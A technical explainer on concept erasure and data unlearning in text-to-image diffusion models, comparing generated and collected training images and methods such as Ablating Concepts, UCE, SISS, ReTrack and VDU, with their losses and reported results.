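# Model-generated images or collected images for concept erasure in diffusion models

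## How erasure training works and what the images are for

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. These models turn a written prompt into a picture, and developers train them on enormous collections of images scraped from the web. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) point out that these collections often include copyrighted work and personal photographs, and that the models can imitate living artists or reproduce single training images. The target concept is what the developer wants to remove, and the anchor concept is what the model should produce instead. In the paper's running example, the target is Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, and the anchor is an ordinary cat.

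Most erasure methods fine-tune the model, which means they briefly continue its training with a changed objective. This usually requires images. The model can make them itself (model-generated images), or someone can gather photographs, artworks or a ready-made dataset (collected images). Why the choice matters depends on how a diffusion model uses images during training.

### Learning to remove noise

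A diffusion model learns from damaged pictures. A training step takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a step number $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, a separate random value for every pixel:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used $T = 1000$ steps. Under their schedule, the original pixel values keep about 95% of their strength at step 100, 28% at step 500 and less than 1% at step 1000, when the image is almost all noise.

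The network, with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy image and the step number and outputs a guess at the noise, $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. The standard loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\varepsilon,\,t}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

The training program adds known noise to a training image, has the network predict that noise, squares the difference, and averages the result over images, noise draws and steps. The correct answer is always known because the program added the noise itself. The theory behind the method gives a version of this average that weights the steps unequally, but Ho and colleagues got better pictures from the plain average.

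Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise. Each step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise, until a clean picture is left.

No network could recover the exact noise from one noisy picture, because many combinations of image and noise give the same $x_t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the loss is an ordinary regression whose best solution is the average noise given $x_t$. This average covers all the training images that could have produced $x_t$, each weighted by how likely it is to have done so. Changing the training images therefore changes the correct prediction, and image-based erasure relies on this effect.

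### Latents, text and guidance

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training the strongest pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 GPU days. To reduce this computation, Rombach and colleagues trained an encoder that compresses each image into a small grid of numbers, the latent $z$, and a decoder that turns a latent back into a picture. Their method became Stable Diffusion. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Noising and denoising then happen on latents. A collected photograph has to pass through the encoder before erasure training can use it, whereas an image the model has just generated already exists as a latent.

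The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and at several layers of the denoising network each part of the image computes a query and compares it with keys derived from the text. The better a key matches, the more of that word's value flows into that part of the image. With the encoded prompt $c$ as an extra input, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(z_0,\,c),\,\varepsilon,\,t}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

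and the average now runs over pairs of image and caption.

At generation time almost all of these systems also use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replaced the condition (here, the prompt) with an empty token $\varnothing$ at random, with some fixed probability, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. Generation then combines the two predictions:

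$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

With $w = 0$ this is the plain conditional prediction. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever the prompt adds. *Generative Models* (2026) instead uses a weight $\lambda = 1 + w$, so $\lambda = 0$ ignores the prompt and guidance in the usual sense starts above $\lambda = 1$.

Ho and Salimans show that raising the guidance weight makes individual samples look better but reduces their variety. A developer who generates training images at high guidance therefore gets clean, typical pictures of the concept, but from a narrower range than the model can produce. Some erasure methods also reuse the guidance formula with its sign reversed to push the model away from a prompt.

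### The retrained model as a reference

Concept erasure is closely related to data unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training images. Let $D$ be the original training set, $D_f$ the part to forget, and $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ the rest. In both fields, the ideal is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone.

Data unlearning has an exact reference. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) call it a "concrete gold standard" and say that concept unlearning has none. By this standard, the model should stop generating the deleted images, with the sensible exception of any it could have produced by generalising from the images that remain.

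Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, also use a retrained model as the reference for concept erasure. To erase Grumpy Cat from a model trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of captioned images, they define $D_f$ as every item that contains Grumpy Cat and take the model retrained without $D_f$ as the ground truth. They reasonably object that earlier evaluations treated the original model's pictures as correct. Stable Diffusion draws Tokyo Tower with the wrong shape, so a model that draws it differently after erasure hasn't necessarily got worse. But Fuchi and Takagi lacked the resources to retrain, and the training data of the model's text encoder are not public, so they judged the results mostly by eye.

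Alberti and colleagues seem closer to the truth about concepts. A list of images fully defines a data-unlearning request, but erasing a style or a person requires somebody to decide which of billions of pictures "contain" it, and captions will miss many of them. The exception for generalisation also suits concepts poorly. A model retrained without pictures of Grumpy Cat could probably still draw a scowling cat from a detailed description, and the person who asked for the erasure may want that gone too. Retraining also wouldn't replace the erased concept with any particular anchor concept. For concept erasure, the retrained model is therefore mainly a thought experiment, most useful as a reminder that the original model's output isn't the only acceptable one for prompts about other concepts.

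*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes "erased" models that have lost a concept from those that only avoid it when a prompt names it. The two can look alike because both return a coherent picture without the concept. Retraining would produce the first kind of model, but fine-tuning is not guaranteed to.

### Target, anchor and retain images

Images have three roles in erasure training, and each role corresponds to something the loss does with them.

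Target images show the concept to be erased. The most direct way to use them is to train the model to increase its loss on them. Fuchi and Takagi do this with four real images per concept, changing only the text encoder and stopping early. Kumari and colleagues tried a version of loss maximisation on the denoising network and found that it damaged neighbouring concepts.

Anchor images show the replacement. Training can pair them with the wrong caption on purpose, for instance a picture of some random cat with the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat", and then apply the ordinary loss:

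$$L_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{target}})\big\|^2, \qquad z_t \text{ made from an anchor image}$$

A variant drops the true noise as the answer and uses what a frozen original, an unchanged copy of the model from before erasure, predicts for the anchor prompt:

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t, t, c_{\text{anchor}}) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{target}})\big\|^2$$

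Kumari and colleagues compared the two approaches. To save memory, they took the anchor prediction from the network being trained, with gradients blocked, instead of keeping a second copy. Matching predictions converged faster than matching the noise and did less harm to surrounding concepts. The second formula still needs a noisy input, $z_t$, even though the model supplies the target, and the choice of image source determines where that input comes from.

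Retain images show content that the model must still generate as before. They keep their own captions, and training applies either the ordinary loss or a penalty for departing from the frozen original model. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) uses the penalty with related prompts such as "cat" and "pig" when erasing "dog". It does this because erasure can either leave traces of the target, such as its synonyms or subtypes (under-erasure), or remove concepts that merely resemble it (over-erasure). The full objective is usually $L_{\text{erase}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of retention relative to erasure.

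For the Grumpy Cat case the possible sources look like this:

| Role | What the images show | If the model generates them | If someone collects them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Grumpy Cat | Outputs for prompts that name Grumpy Cat | Photographs of the animal |
| Anchor | Ordinary cats | Outputs for the same prompts with "cat" instead | Photographs of other cats |
| Retain | Other breeds, dogs, unrelated scenes | Outputs of the frozen original | Part of the original training set, or another captioned dataset |

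A method need not use images in all three roles, and one image can fill two of them. Kumari and colleagues also train on their anchor images with the correct caption, so that erasing "Grumpy Cat", a phrase that contains the word "cat", does not damage ordinary cats. Images for different roles can come from different sources, so a developer could erase with generated images and protect with collected ones. The original training set is the natural source of retain images, but few people outside the company that trained the model have it. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming full access to that set and proposes one that needs only the data to forget.

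Some methods need no images at all. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) sorts the field into training-based methods, methods that intervene while the model generates, and methods that edit the weights directly by formula. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is a well-known example of the last kind. It looks for a new version $W$ of the matrices that carry text into the image network, by solving

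$$\min_W \sum_i \big\|W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|W - W_{\text{old}}\big\|^2$$

where $c_i$ is the encoding of a prompt for the target and $c_i^*$ that of a prompt for the anchor. The first term makes "Van Gogh style" arrive in the image network looking like "art". The second keeps the matrix near its old value. Nothing in the expression refers to a picture, and the solution comes from a direct calculation with no training loop.

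The drawback, according to *TEA* (2026), is that such edits remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which are worded to bring the concept back. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) makes the same criticism and describes newer work that adds reference images to cover what text alone misses. Both papers propose competing methods, so neither is a neutral source, but this weakness is to be expected in an edit fitted to a list of prompts.

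Researchers developed nearly all of these methods around the first generation of Stable Diffusion. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that newer models such as FLUX and SD3.5 train by flow matching, a related objective, and that erasure methods need careful adaptation to them. Flow matching still averages an error over noised training images, so the argument that follows applies to those models too.

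### Why the source matters

Divide everything the network might receive as input, noisy image and prompt together, into regions. The training loss is then a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_r p_{\text{train}}(r)\,L_r(\theta)$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}(r)$ is the share of training inputs that fall in region $r$, and $L_r$ is the average error there. A region with no training images has zero weight, so even a large error there does not affect any update.

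Song and Ermon (2019) demonstrated the effect on a toy problem in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. They trained a network to estimate the direction in which data become denser, which is equivalent to predicting noise up to a scaling factor. The training points came from two clusters, with one fifth around (−5, −5) and four fifths around (5, 5). The network's estimates were reliable only near the clusters, because training had supplied no evidence in the empty space between and around them.

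The problem is worse in erasure than in that experiment because erasure starts from a finished model that already draws the target concept well. Song and Ermon trained from scratch, so their network had learned nothing useful in the empty regions. An erased model tends to keep its ability to draw the concept wherever the training images don't cover.

Training corrects the model mostly, but not only, where its images lie, for two reasons. First, noise blurs the borders between regions. Song and Ermon add large amounts of noise because it fills the sparse regions. At the noisiest steps, a photograph and a pencil drawing of the same cat are nearly indistinguishable, so training on one should correct the model for the other. This should happen less at the less noisy steps, where the two images differ more. Second, the network uses the same weights in every region, so a correction made in one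 spreads to others. This helps when the correction reaches an unusual view of the target but does harm when it reaches a different cat.

An invented example puts numbers on it. Suppose that when a model produces the concept, the picture falls in region A (say, photographs) 90% of the time and in region B (drawings) 10% of the time. Erasure training uses images from A only. Afterwards the remaining error, on a scale where 0 is complete erasure and 1 is none, is 0.05 in A and 0.8 in B. On the model's own mix of outputs the average error is

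$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.125$$

and on a test set split evenly between the regions it is

$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.425$$

The same model does more than three times worse on the second test. The first figure applies to people typing ordinary prompts, and the second to someone trying to get the concept back, who will look for B.

Collected images can miss the pictures that the model produces most often. If the developer in the invented case collects only drawings instead, the errors swap, to 0.8 in A and 0.05 in B. The even test again gives 0.425, but the error on the model's own outputs is now 0.725.

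Model-generated images can come from B as well as A. A thousand independent samples from this model would include about a hundred from B, but four samples would miss B about 66% of the time. A large set can also miss B if the prompts are all alike or the guidance is high. Even in a representative sample, B carries only a tenth of the weight in the loss, so a developer who expects deliberate attacks has reason to give it more.

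## When the request is to remove particular training images

Before choosing a source of images, a developer has to settle what the request covers. Suppose a photographer asks a company to remove her three photographs of Grumpy Cat from its model. This is a request for data unlearning. The model may still draw Grumpy Cat afterward because it also learned from other people's pictures, and erasing the whole concept would remove far more than she asked for. If the cat's owner wants the model to stop drawing Grumpy Cat altogether, that is a request for concept erasure, and removing the three photographs would do little to meet it.

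*Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) links the demand for data unlearning to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people request deletion of their personal data under certain conditions.

Data unlearning normally requires the original image files, because training has to change the model's predictions for noisy versions of those exact images, and the direct way to make these inputs is to add noise to the originals. The model's own samples can rarely replace them. CelebA-HQ, a dataset researchers often use for these tests, contains 30,000 celebrity faces. Even if a model reproduced every face as often as it occurs in the data, a given face would appear on average once in 30,000 samples, and a developer would need about 90,000 samples for a 95% chance of getting it. The real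 rate is probably far lower, because a model that generalises well mostly generates new faces. Recognising a copy among the samples would also require the original file.

Generated images can replace the original files only for images that occur many times in the training data. Alberti and colleagues trained a model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after adding a picture of one T-shirt at a rate of 1%. The T-shirt then appeared in 0.74% of the model's outputs. Stable Diffusion has also memorised some web images, and its near-copies of them can replace the files.

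Needing the image files can create a legal problem. Alberti and colleagues caution that unlearning may not be enough for copyrighted images, because the process uses them again.

### Training on the remaining images

The obvious method, called naive deletion, is to continue ordinary training on the remaining images $D_r$ and leave out the images to forget, $D_f$. The training loss is the right one, since training a model from scratch with it would produce the retrained model.

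Training a finished model on only the kept images works slowly. In *ReTrack*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the same gap in coverage that can leave parts of a concept unerased: every noisy input starts from a kept image, so training rarely reaches the region around the removed images.

Alberti and colleagues measured this on CelebA-HQ. They picked six faces at random and removed each in a separate run of 60 training steps. To test a model, they added noise to the removed face up to step 250, where the original pixel values keep about 72% of their strength, and had the model denoise it. They then compared the result with the original using SSCD, a similarity score from a network that detects copied images. The average score was 0.87 both before and after naive deletion. However, each run used only 60 batches of 64 images, or 3,840 images, about an eighth of the dataset,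 so this result doesn't rule out that longer training would help.

On the T-shirt model, 300 steps of naive deletion cut the share of T-shirts from 0.74% to 0.04%, but the T-shirt image remained likely under the model. Its negative log-likelihood, which rises as an image becomes less probable, went only from 1.00 to 1.19, compared with 6.17 for a model retrained without the T-shirt.

The opposite approach, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the removed images without using the kept ones. On CelebA-HQ, it lowered the similarity score to 0.02 but raised the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between sets of generated and real images, from 30.3 to 334.3. The model had become so poor at generating faces in general that its failure to reproduce a removed face was little evidence of selective forgetting.

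### SISS: subtracting the removed images

Alberti and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores (SISS). If the full training set $D$ has $n$ images and $D_f$ has $k$, the naive deletion loss equals the loss on everything minus the loss on the removed part:

$$L_{D_r}(\theta) = \frac{n}{n-k}\,L_D(\theta) - \frac{k}{n-k}\,L_{D_f}(\theta)$$

Subtracting this term performs gradient ascent on the removed images. Multiplying it by $1+s$, with $s > 0$, makes the model forget them more strongly than naive deletion would.

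Computed directly, the two terms need two passes through the network, one for a noisy training image and one for a noisy removed image. SISS uses a single noisy image $m_t$ for both. The program draws $x$ from the full training set and $a$ from the removed images, then samples $m_t$ from a mixture centred on scaled copies of the two:

$$q_\lambda(m_t \mid x,a) = (1-\lambda)\,q(m_t \mid x) + \lambda\,q(m_t \mid a)$$

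In other words, it adds noise to $a$ with probability $\lambda$ and to $x$ otherwise. Write $e_x = (m_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ for the noise that would have turned $x$ into $m_t$, and $e_a$ for the same quantity with $a$. The loss is then

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{n-k}\,\frac{q(m_t|x)}{q_\lambda(m_t|x,a)}\,\big\|e_x - \varepsilon_\theta(m_t,t)\big\|^2 - (1+s)\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,\frac{q(m_t|a)}{q_\lambda(m_t|x,a)}\,\big\|e_a - \varepsilon_\theta(m_t,t)\big\|^2\right]$$

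The density ratios correct for sampling from the mixture. If $m_t$ came from the removed image at a low noise level, $x$ is very unlikely to have produced it, so the first ratio is close to zero and the update is almost pure gradient ascent. If $m_t$ came from $x$, the second term vanishes and the update is ordinary training.

The mixing weight $\lambda$ sets how often each kind of update happens. The expected loss is the same for every value strictly between 0 and 1, but short training runs behave differently depending on the weight. A weight of 0 acts like naive deletion and a weight of 1 like gradient ascent. Alberti and colleagues chose 0.5, which keeps the updates stable because neither ratio can exceed 2. They also adjusted $s$ during training to keep the subtracted term's gradient at about 10% of the size of the other term's.

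On CelebA-HQ, SISS lowered the similarity score from 0.87 to 0.36. Its FID was 25.1, compared with 30.3 for the original model and 19.6 for naive deletion. Extra training evidently improved this model, so naive deletion is the fairer baseline, and by that estimate forgetting raised FID by about five points. Computing the two terms separately did better on both measures (0.32 and 20.1) but took twice the computation and memory. The forgetting therefore comes from the subtracted term, and the mixture mainly reduces the computation and memory needed.

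On the T-shirt model, SISS brought the measured share of T-shirts to zero and the negative log-likelihood to 8.09. Alberti and colleagues count this as an improvement on retraining, which scored 6.17. By their own definition of the goal, it looks more like an overshoot, because a model that had never seen the T-shirt would assign it a higher likelihood than this one does.

*Adaptive-λ SISS in Machine Unlearning for DDPM & VAE* (Dini and Jafari, 2025) replaces the fixed mixing weight in SISS with a small network that sets $\lambda$ at each step from the current losses on kept and removed images and the sizes of their gradients. Dini and Jafari tested it on MNIST after mixing pictures of trousers into the digit class "1" at a ratio of one to ten. On the kept images, the adaptive version had an FID of 39.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary SISS and 32.9 before unlearning.

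The results on the removed images are contradictory. A greater distance from those images should mean more forgetting, but ordinary SISS scored higher on FID (244 against 215), while the adaptive version scored higher on the related Kernel Inception Distance (1.72 against 0.83). The theory also has a gap, because the expected SISS loss for a fixed $s$ doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so minimising it gives the small network no real basis for choosing one value over another.

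### ReTrack: giving the model somewhere else to go

SISS pushes predictions away from a removed image without specifying what should replace them. ReTrack supplies a destination. Shi and colleagues add noise to the removed image $a$, as before, but train the network to denoise the result towards similar images that remain in the training set:

$$L_{\text{redirect}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{r \in N(a)} w_t(r)\,\big\|e_r - \varepsilon_\theta(m_t,t)\big\|^2, \qquad w_t(r) = \frac{q(m_t|r)}{\sum_{r' \in N(a)} q(m_t|r')}$$

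Here $m_t$ always comes from $a$, and $N(a)$ is a set of kept images. If $N(a)$ contained every kept image, the best prediction for $m_t$ would be exactly what a model trained only on $D_r$ would learn. The loss would then have the same ideal solution as naive deletion, but it would train the model in the region that naive deletion rarely covers.

Summing over the whole dataset at each step would take too long. The weights shrink exponentially with squared distance, so Shi and colleagues sum over only the ten nearest neighbours of each removed image, which they find once before training. This approximation is crude at the noisiest steps, where almost any kept image could have produced $m_t$, but in the T-shirt test, using anywhere from 1 to 1,000 neighbours made hardly any difference.

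The full method also includes ordinary training on the kept images. Without this training, the FID in the T-shirt test worsened from 2.1 to 14.2.

After 50 steps, none of ReTrack's 50,000 samples showed a T-shirt, compared with 0.05% for SISS and 0.36% for naive deletion. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ReTrack lowered the similarity score from 0.54 to 0.37, while SISS lowered it to 0.45. ReTrack's lead was less certain on CelebA-HQ, where its score averaged 0.41 over ten faces (standard deviation 0.16), compared with 0.50 for SISS (standard deviation 0.11).

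When the deleted image is a face, ReTrack redirects the model toward neighbouring photographs, which show other people. If the redirection worked too well, the model might start to reproduce one of their faces instead of the deleted one. Measuring similarity to the deleted face would not detect this, so anyone using ReTrack on personal data should also compare the outputs with the neighbouring photographs.

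### When only the images to be removed are available

SISS and ReTrack both draw on the remaining training images throughout. A developer who has only the files named in the request needs another way to protect the model. The method in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, called Variational Diffusion Unlearning (VDU), restrains the weights instead:

$$L(\theta) = -(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0 \in D_f}\Big[c_t\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2\Big] + \gamma \sum_i \frac{(\theta_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

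The first term raises the error on the removed images, scaled by a fixed factor $c_t$ for each noise level. The second penalises changes to the network. For each weight $\theta_i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and spread across several trained copies of the model. The penalty is larger for moving a weight that was almost the same in every copy than for moving one that varied. The setting $\gamma$ balances the two terms.

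Requiring trained copies replaces one kind of access with another. For MNIST, the researchers trained five models independently. Snapshots from a single training run also worked, with slightly worse results. For Stable Diffusion, they used four public versions, 1.1 to 1.4, of about 4 GB each. Shi and colleagues left VDU out of their comparison because they found it impractical to obtain independently trained models.

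The experiments with VDU removed whole classes or features, not single images. After one pass over the MNIST images of the digit 1, the model generated 75% fewer 1s, with an FID of 14.4 on the remaining digits. Five passes eliminated the 1s but raised the FID to 219. One pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the other digits reduced the 1s by 90% with an FID of only 5.9, so *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* recommends fine-tuning when the remaining images are available.

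The requests here and in the CelebA-HQ experiment differ, so the results don't necessarily conflict, even though fine-tuning on the remaining images achieved nothing on CelebA-HQ. The digit 1 makes up about a tenth of MNIST, and a network fine-tuned for a whole pass without any 1s gets no training that would preserve its ability to generate them. A single face resembles thousands of others in the dataset, and training on those helps preserve the predictions that produce it. VDU was therefore tested on something closer to concept erasure, and how well it would remove one photograph is an open question.

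Even a few kept images help. Following VDU with one pass over 50 images from each remaining class raised the reduction for the digit 1 to 89% and lowered the FID to 7.5.

### One request after another

Deletion requests arrive over months, and a company has to keep honouring earlier requests as it handles new ones. Jeong and colleagues found that the similarity score for the first deleted image can rise again as a model processes later requests. In their setting, the company can't fix this by unlearning the image again because it discards each file after handling the request.

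Their method, built on ReTrack, keeps a record of what each deletion changed. Before and after a deletion, they run the model on the same few noisy versions of the image and store the difference $d = y^+ - y^-$ between the two predictions. During later requests, the program checks whether the current prediction $y$ has moved back along that direction, and if so it applies the penalty

$$\max\left(0,\; -\Big\langle y - y^+,\, \frac{d}{\|d\|} \Big\rangle\right)^2$$

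The method penalises only weight changes that move the model back towards the deleted image. It keeps a fixed number of records so that storage doesn't grow with the number of requests, and it favours records that respond to different changes in the weights.

The results below come from CelebA-HQ. The two studies used different faces and training lengths, so the results for one request and for fifty are only roughly comparable.

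| Method | One request, Shi and colleagues: SSCD / FID | Fifty in a row, Jeong and colleagues: SSCD / FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive deletion | 0.89 / 22.2 | 0.86 / 20.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.14 / 424.6 | 0.11 / 441.5 |
| SISS | 0.50 / 22.0 | 0.68 / 38.8 |
| ReTrack | 0.41 / 21.3 | 0.41 / 31.5 |
| ReTrack with stored records | not tested | 0.40 / 25.5 |

Adding the stored records to plain ReTrack improves results by less than the variation between runs. The standard deviations over three runs were about 0.07 for SSCD, and 9.5 and 6.2 for the two FIDs. The gains were even smaller on CIFAR-10. These results are clearer evidence for using ReTrack as a base for repeated deletion than for adding the stored records.

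Jeong and colleagues got an FID of 38.8 for SISS, much worse than the 20.3 that Alberti and colleagues reported in the original SISS paper after removing 50 faces in sequence. Jeong and colleagues' result had a standard deviation of 31.1, so a single bad run may account for much of the gap.

A privacy lawyer might object to the records because each contains noisy versions of the deleted image, which would still be easy to recognise at a low noise level. A company that used this method to satisfy a deletion request would have to restrict the records to high noise levels or explain why it still holds them.

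### Finding the training images behind an output

The photographer may not know whether her pictures influenced the model. Unlearning can also help her find out, if it starts from a generated picture. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) look for the training images that most influenced a given generated picture. They count training images as influential if a new model trained without them would fail to reproduce the picture.

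To find which training images most influenced a generated image, one method unlearns the generated image, because retraining the model for every possible set of training images is infeasible. It raises the model's loss on the generated image while protecting unrelated concepts, then measures how much the loss has risen on each training image. The training images with the largest increases are ranked as the most influential.

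A short calculation shows why this reversal is reasonable. Let $\hat z$ be the generated picture, $z$ a training image and $F$ the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights. A small step that unlearns $\hat z$ changes the weights by $\eta F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat z)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To first order, the loss on $z$ then rises by

$$\eta\,\nabla L(z)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla L(\hat z)$$

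Swapping $z$ and $\hat z$ leaves this expression unchanged, so unlearning the training image would raise the loss on the generated image by as much as unlearning the generated image raises the loss on the training image. A single run that unlearns the generated image therefore gives an estimate for every training image.

To check a ranking, Wang and colleagues remove its top $K$ images from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. If the ranking is good, the new model should have a higher loss on the generated picture and produce a different picture when given the same prompt and starting noise. This leave-K-out test compares attribution methods fairly because each can remove the same number of images, but every ranking requires a full retraining. They ran the test on a model trained on MS-COCO, a set of roughly 118,000 captioned photographs, far fewer than the billions used for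 Stable Diffusion.

Attribution also requires access to the training set, because the method scores every image in it. The photographer could not run it herself unless the company had published its training data.

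## Making a fixed set of images with the model

A fixed generated set is a collection of pictures that the developer makes with the original model before erasure training and reuses throughout it. It requires neither outside images nor the model's training data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write prompts that place the concept in many different scenes.
2. Generate pictures from these prompts with the unaltered model.
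3. Check the pictures and discard any that don't show what the prompt asked for.
4. Pair each picture with the prompt or prompts that training will use for it.
5. Fine-tune the model on the pairs.

*Ablating Concepts* remains a clear example of the whole procedure. Its standard version generates pictures of the anchor concept.

### From prompts to a trained model

To erase Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 210 image captions containing the word "cat". They kept ten for testing and generated 1,000 pictures from the other 200. Each training example consists of a picture of an ordinary cat, the prompt that produced it, and the same prompt with "cat" replaced by "Grumpy Cat".

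For an artist's style, they searched for captions close in meaning to "painting", generated 1,000 paintings from them, and added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh" to the captions to make the target prompts.

The training loss follows from a single aim: the new model's pictures for the target prompt should have the same distribution as the original model's pictures for the anchor prompt. Kumari and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. They apply it to the whole denoising path, from pure noise $z_T$ to the finished latent $z_0$:

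$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{orig}}(z_{0:T}\mid c_{\text{anchor}})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(z_{0:T}\mid c_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Both models start from the same distribution of noise, and each denoising step depends only on the latent before it. The probability of a path is therefore a product of single steps. Inside the logarithm, the starting terms cancel and the product becomes a sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z_t\sim p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot\mid c_{\text{anchor}})}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{orig}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c_{\text{anchor}})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c_{\text{target}})\big)\Big]$$

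Every term now compares two single steps from the same noisy latent. Each step is a Gaussian with a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, and the divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. The mean is a linear combination of $z_t$ and the predicted noise. Since $z_t$ is the same on both sides, it cancels, and the term becomes

$$\eta_t\,\big\|\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,t,c_{\text{anchor}})-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{target}})\big\|^2$$

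With the sampler of Ho and colleagues, $\eta_t = (1-\alpha_t)^2/\big(2\sigma_t^2\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)$, where $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. Kumari and colleagues replace $\eta_t$ with a general weight for each step. Apart from that weight, the loss is the same as the prediction-matching loss from the first section.

One of the two shortcuts in their training program is to add noise to a finished picture, which takes almost no compute. The derivation requires each $z_t$ to come from the original model's own denoising path, which would mean running the sampler from pure noise for every example. The two kinds of noisy latent would have the same distribution if the model reversed the noising process perfectly. Real models don't, and classifier-free guidance probably widens the gap because it changes the path. The network therefore trains on inputs slightly different from those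 it receives when it generates images.

The other shortcut saves memory by using the network being trained in place of a frozen copy of the original. It assumes that the network's prediction for "cat" hardly changes during training. If the network got worse at generating ordinary cats, it would learn to match "Grumpy Cat" to those worse cats, and the loss could still be low. Training on the anchor images with their correct captions counteracts this drift, but Kumari and colleagues report doing so only for Grumpy Cat and for memorised images. For their other concepts, the main protection was presumably the short training time. A developer with enough memory can avoid the problem by keeping a frozen copy.

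### Which loss and which pictures worked better

Kumari and colleagues trained the slower noise-matching version for 200 steps instead of 100, but it still did worse on the cartoon fish Nemo and the *Star Wars* robot R2D2. Raising its learning rate to speed it up left artefacts in the pictures. Matching predictions probably works better because the model's prediction approximates an average over many random draws of noise, which makes it a steadier target than the single draw that was added. Matching predictions had no advantage when they trained only the text embedding.

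Training with the same prediction loss on generated pictures of the target, instead of the anchor, erased characters and objects about as well but did slightly more damage to related concepts. For styles, it was marginally better. Training on target pictures could also remove famous paintings that training on anchor images had missed. For example, a model trained on ordinary paintings still produced *The Starry Night* for the prompt "starry night painting", which doesn't name Van Gogh. Ordinary paintings rarely give the network a noisy input that already looks like a Van Gogh, so its behaviour on such inputs probably changes less. Ten real pictures of the target gave similar results to generated ones, though Grumpy Cat took longer to erase and somebody had to caption the pictures by hand.

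In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested how well the anchor-image version of *Ablating Concepts* removes Van Gogh's style. With ordinary prompts, a classifier found the style in 76% of the original model's pictures and 12% after erasure. The style could still be recovered 77% of the time by UDA, an attack that optimises the prompt to bring the concept back, and 72% of the time by an attack that uses no text. The choice of anchor images can't be the whole explanation for this, because the text-free attack also recovered the style at least 46% of the time from each of the seven other existing methods in the comparison.

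The number of images had little effect. With 200 images instead of 1,000, Kumari and colleagues erased Grumpy Cat about as well and did only slightly more harm to related concepts, and 10,000 images were no better than 1,000. Their standard run has 100 steps with a batch size of 8, or about 800 draws, so it would leave most of a set of 10,000 unused. The number of prompts had a clearer effect, as erasure took longer when they generated the 1,000 images from only 10 or 50 prompts.

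### Removing a memorised image

The same method can stop a model from copying a particular training image if the developer knows a caption that triggers the copy. That caption is the target, and the anchor is a set of paraphrases that should produce similar but new pictures.

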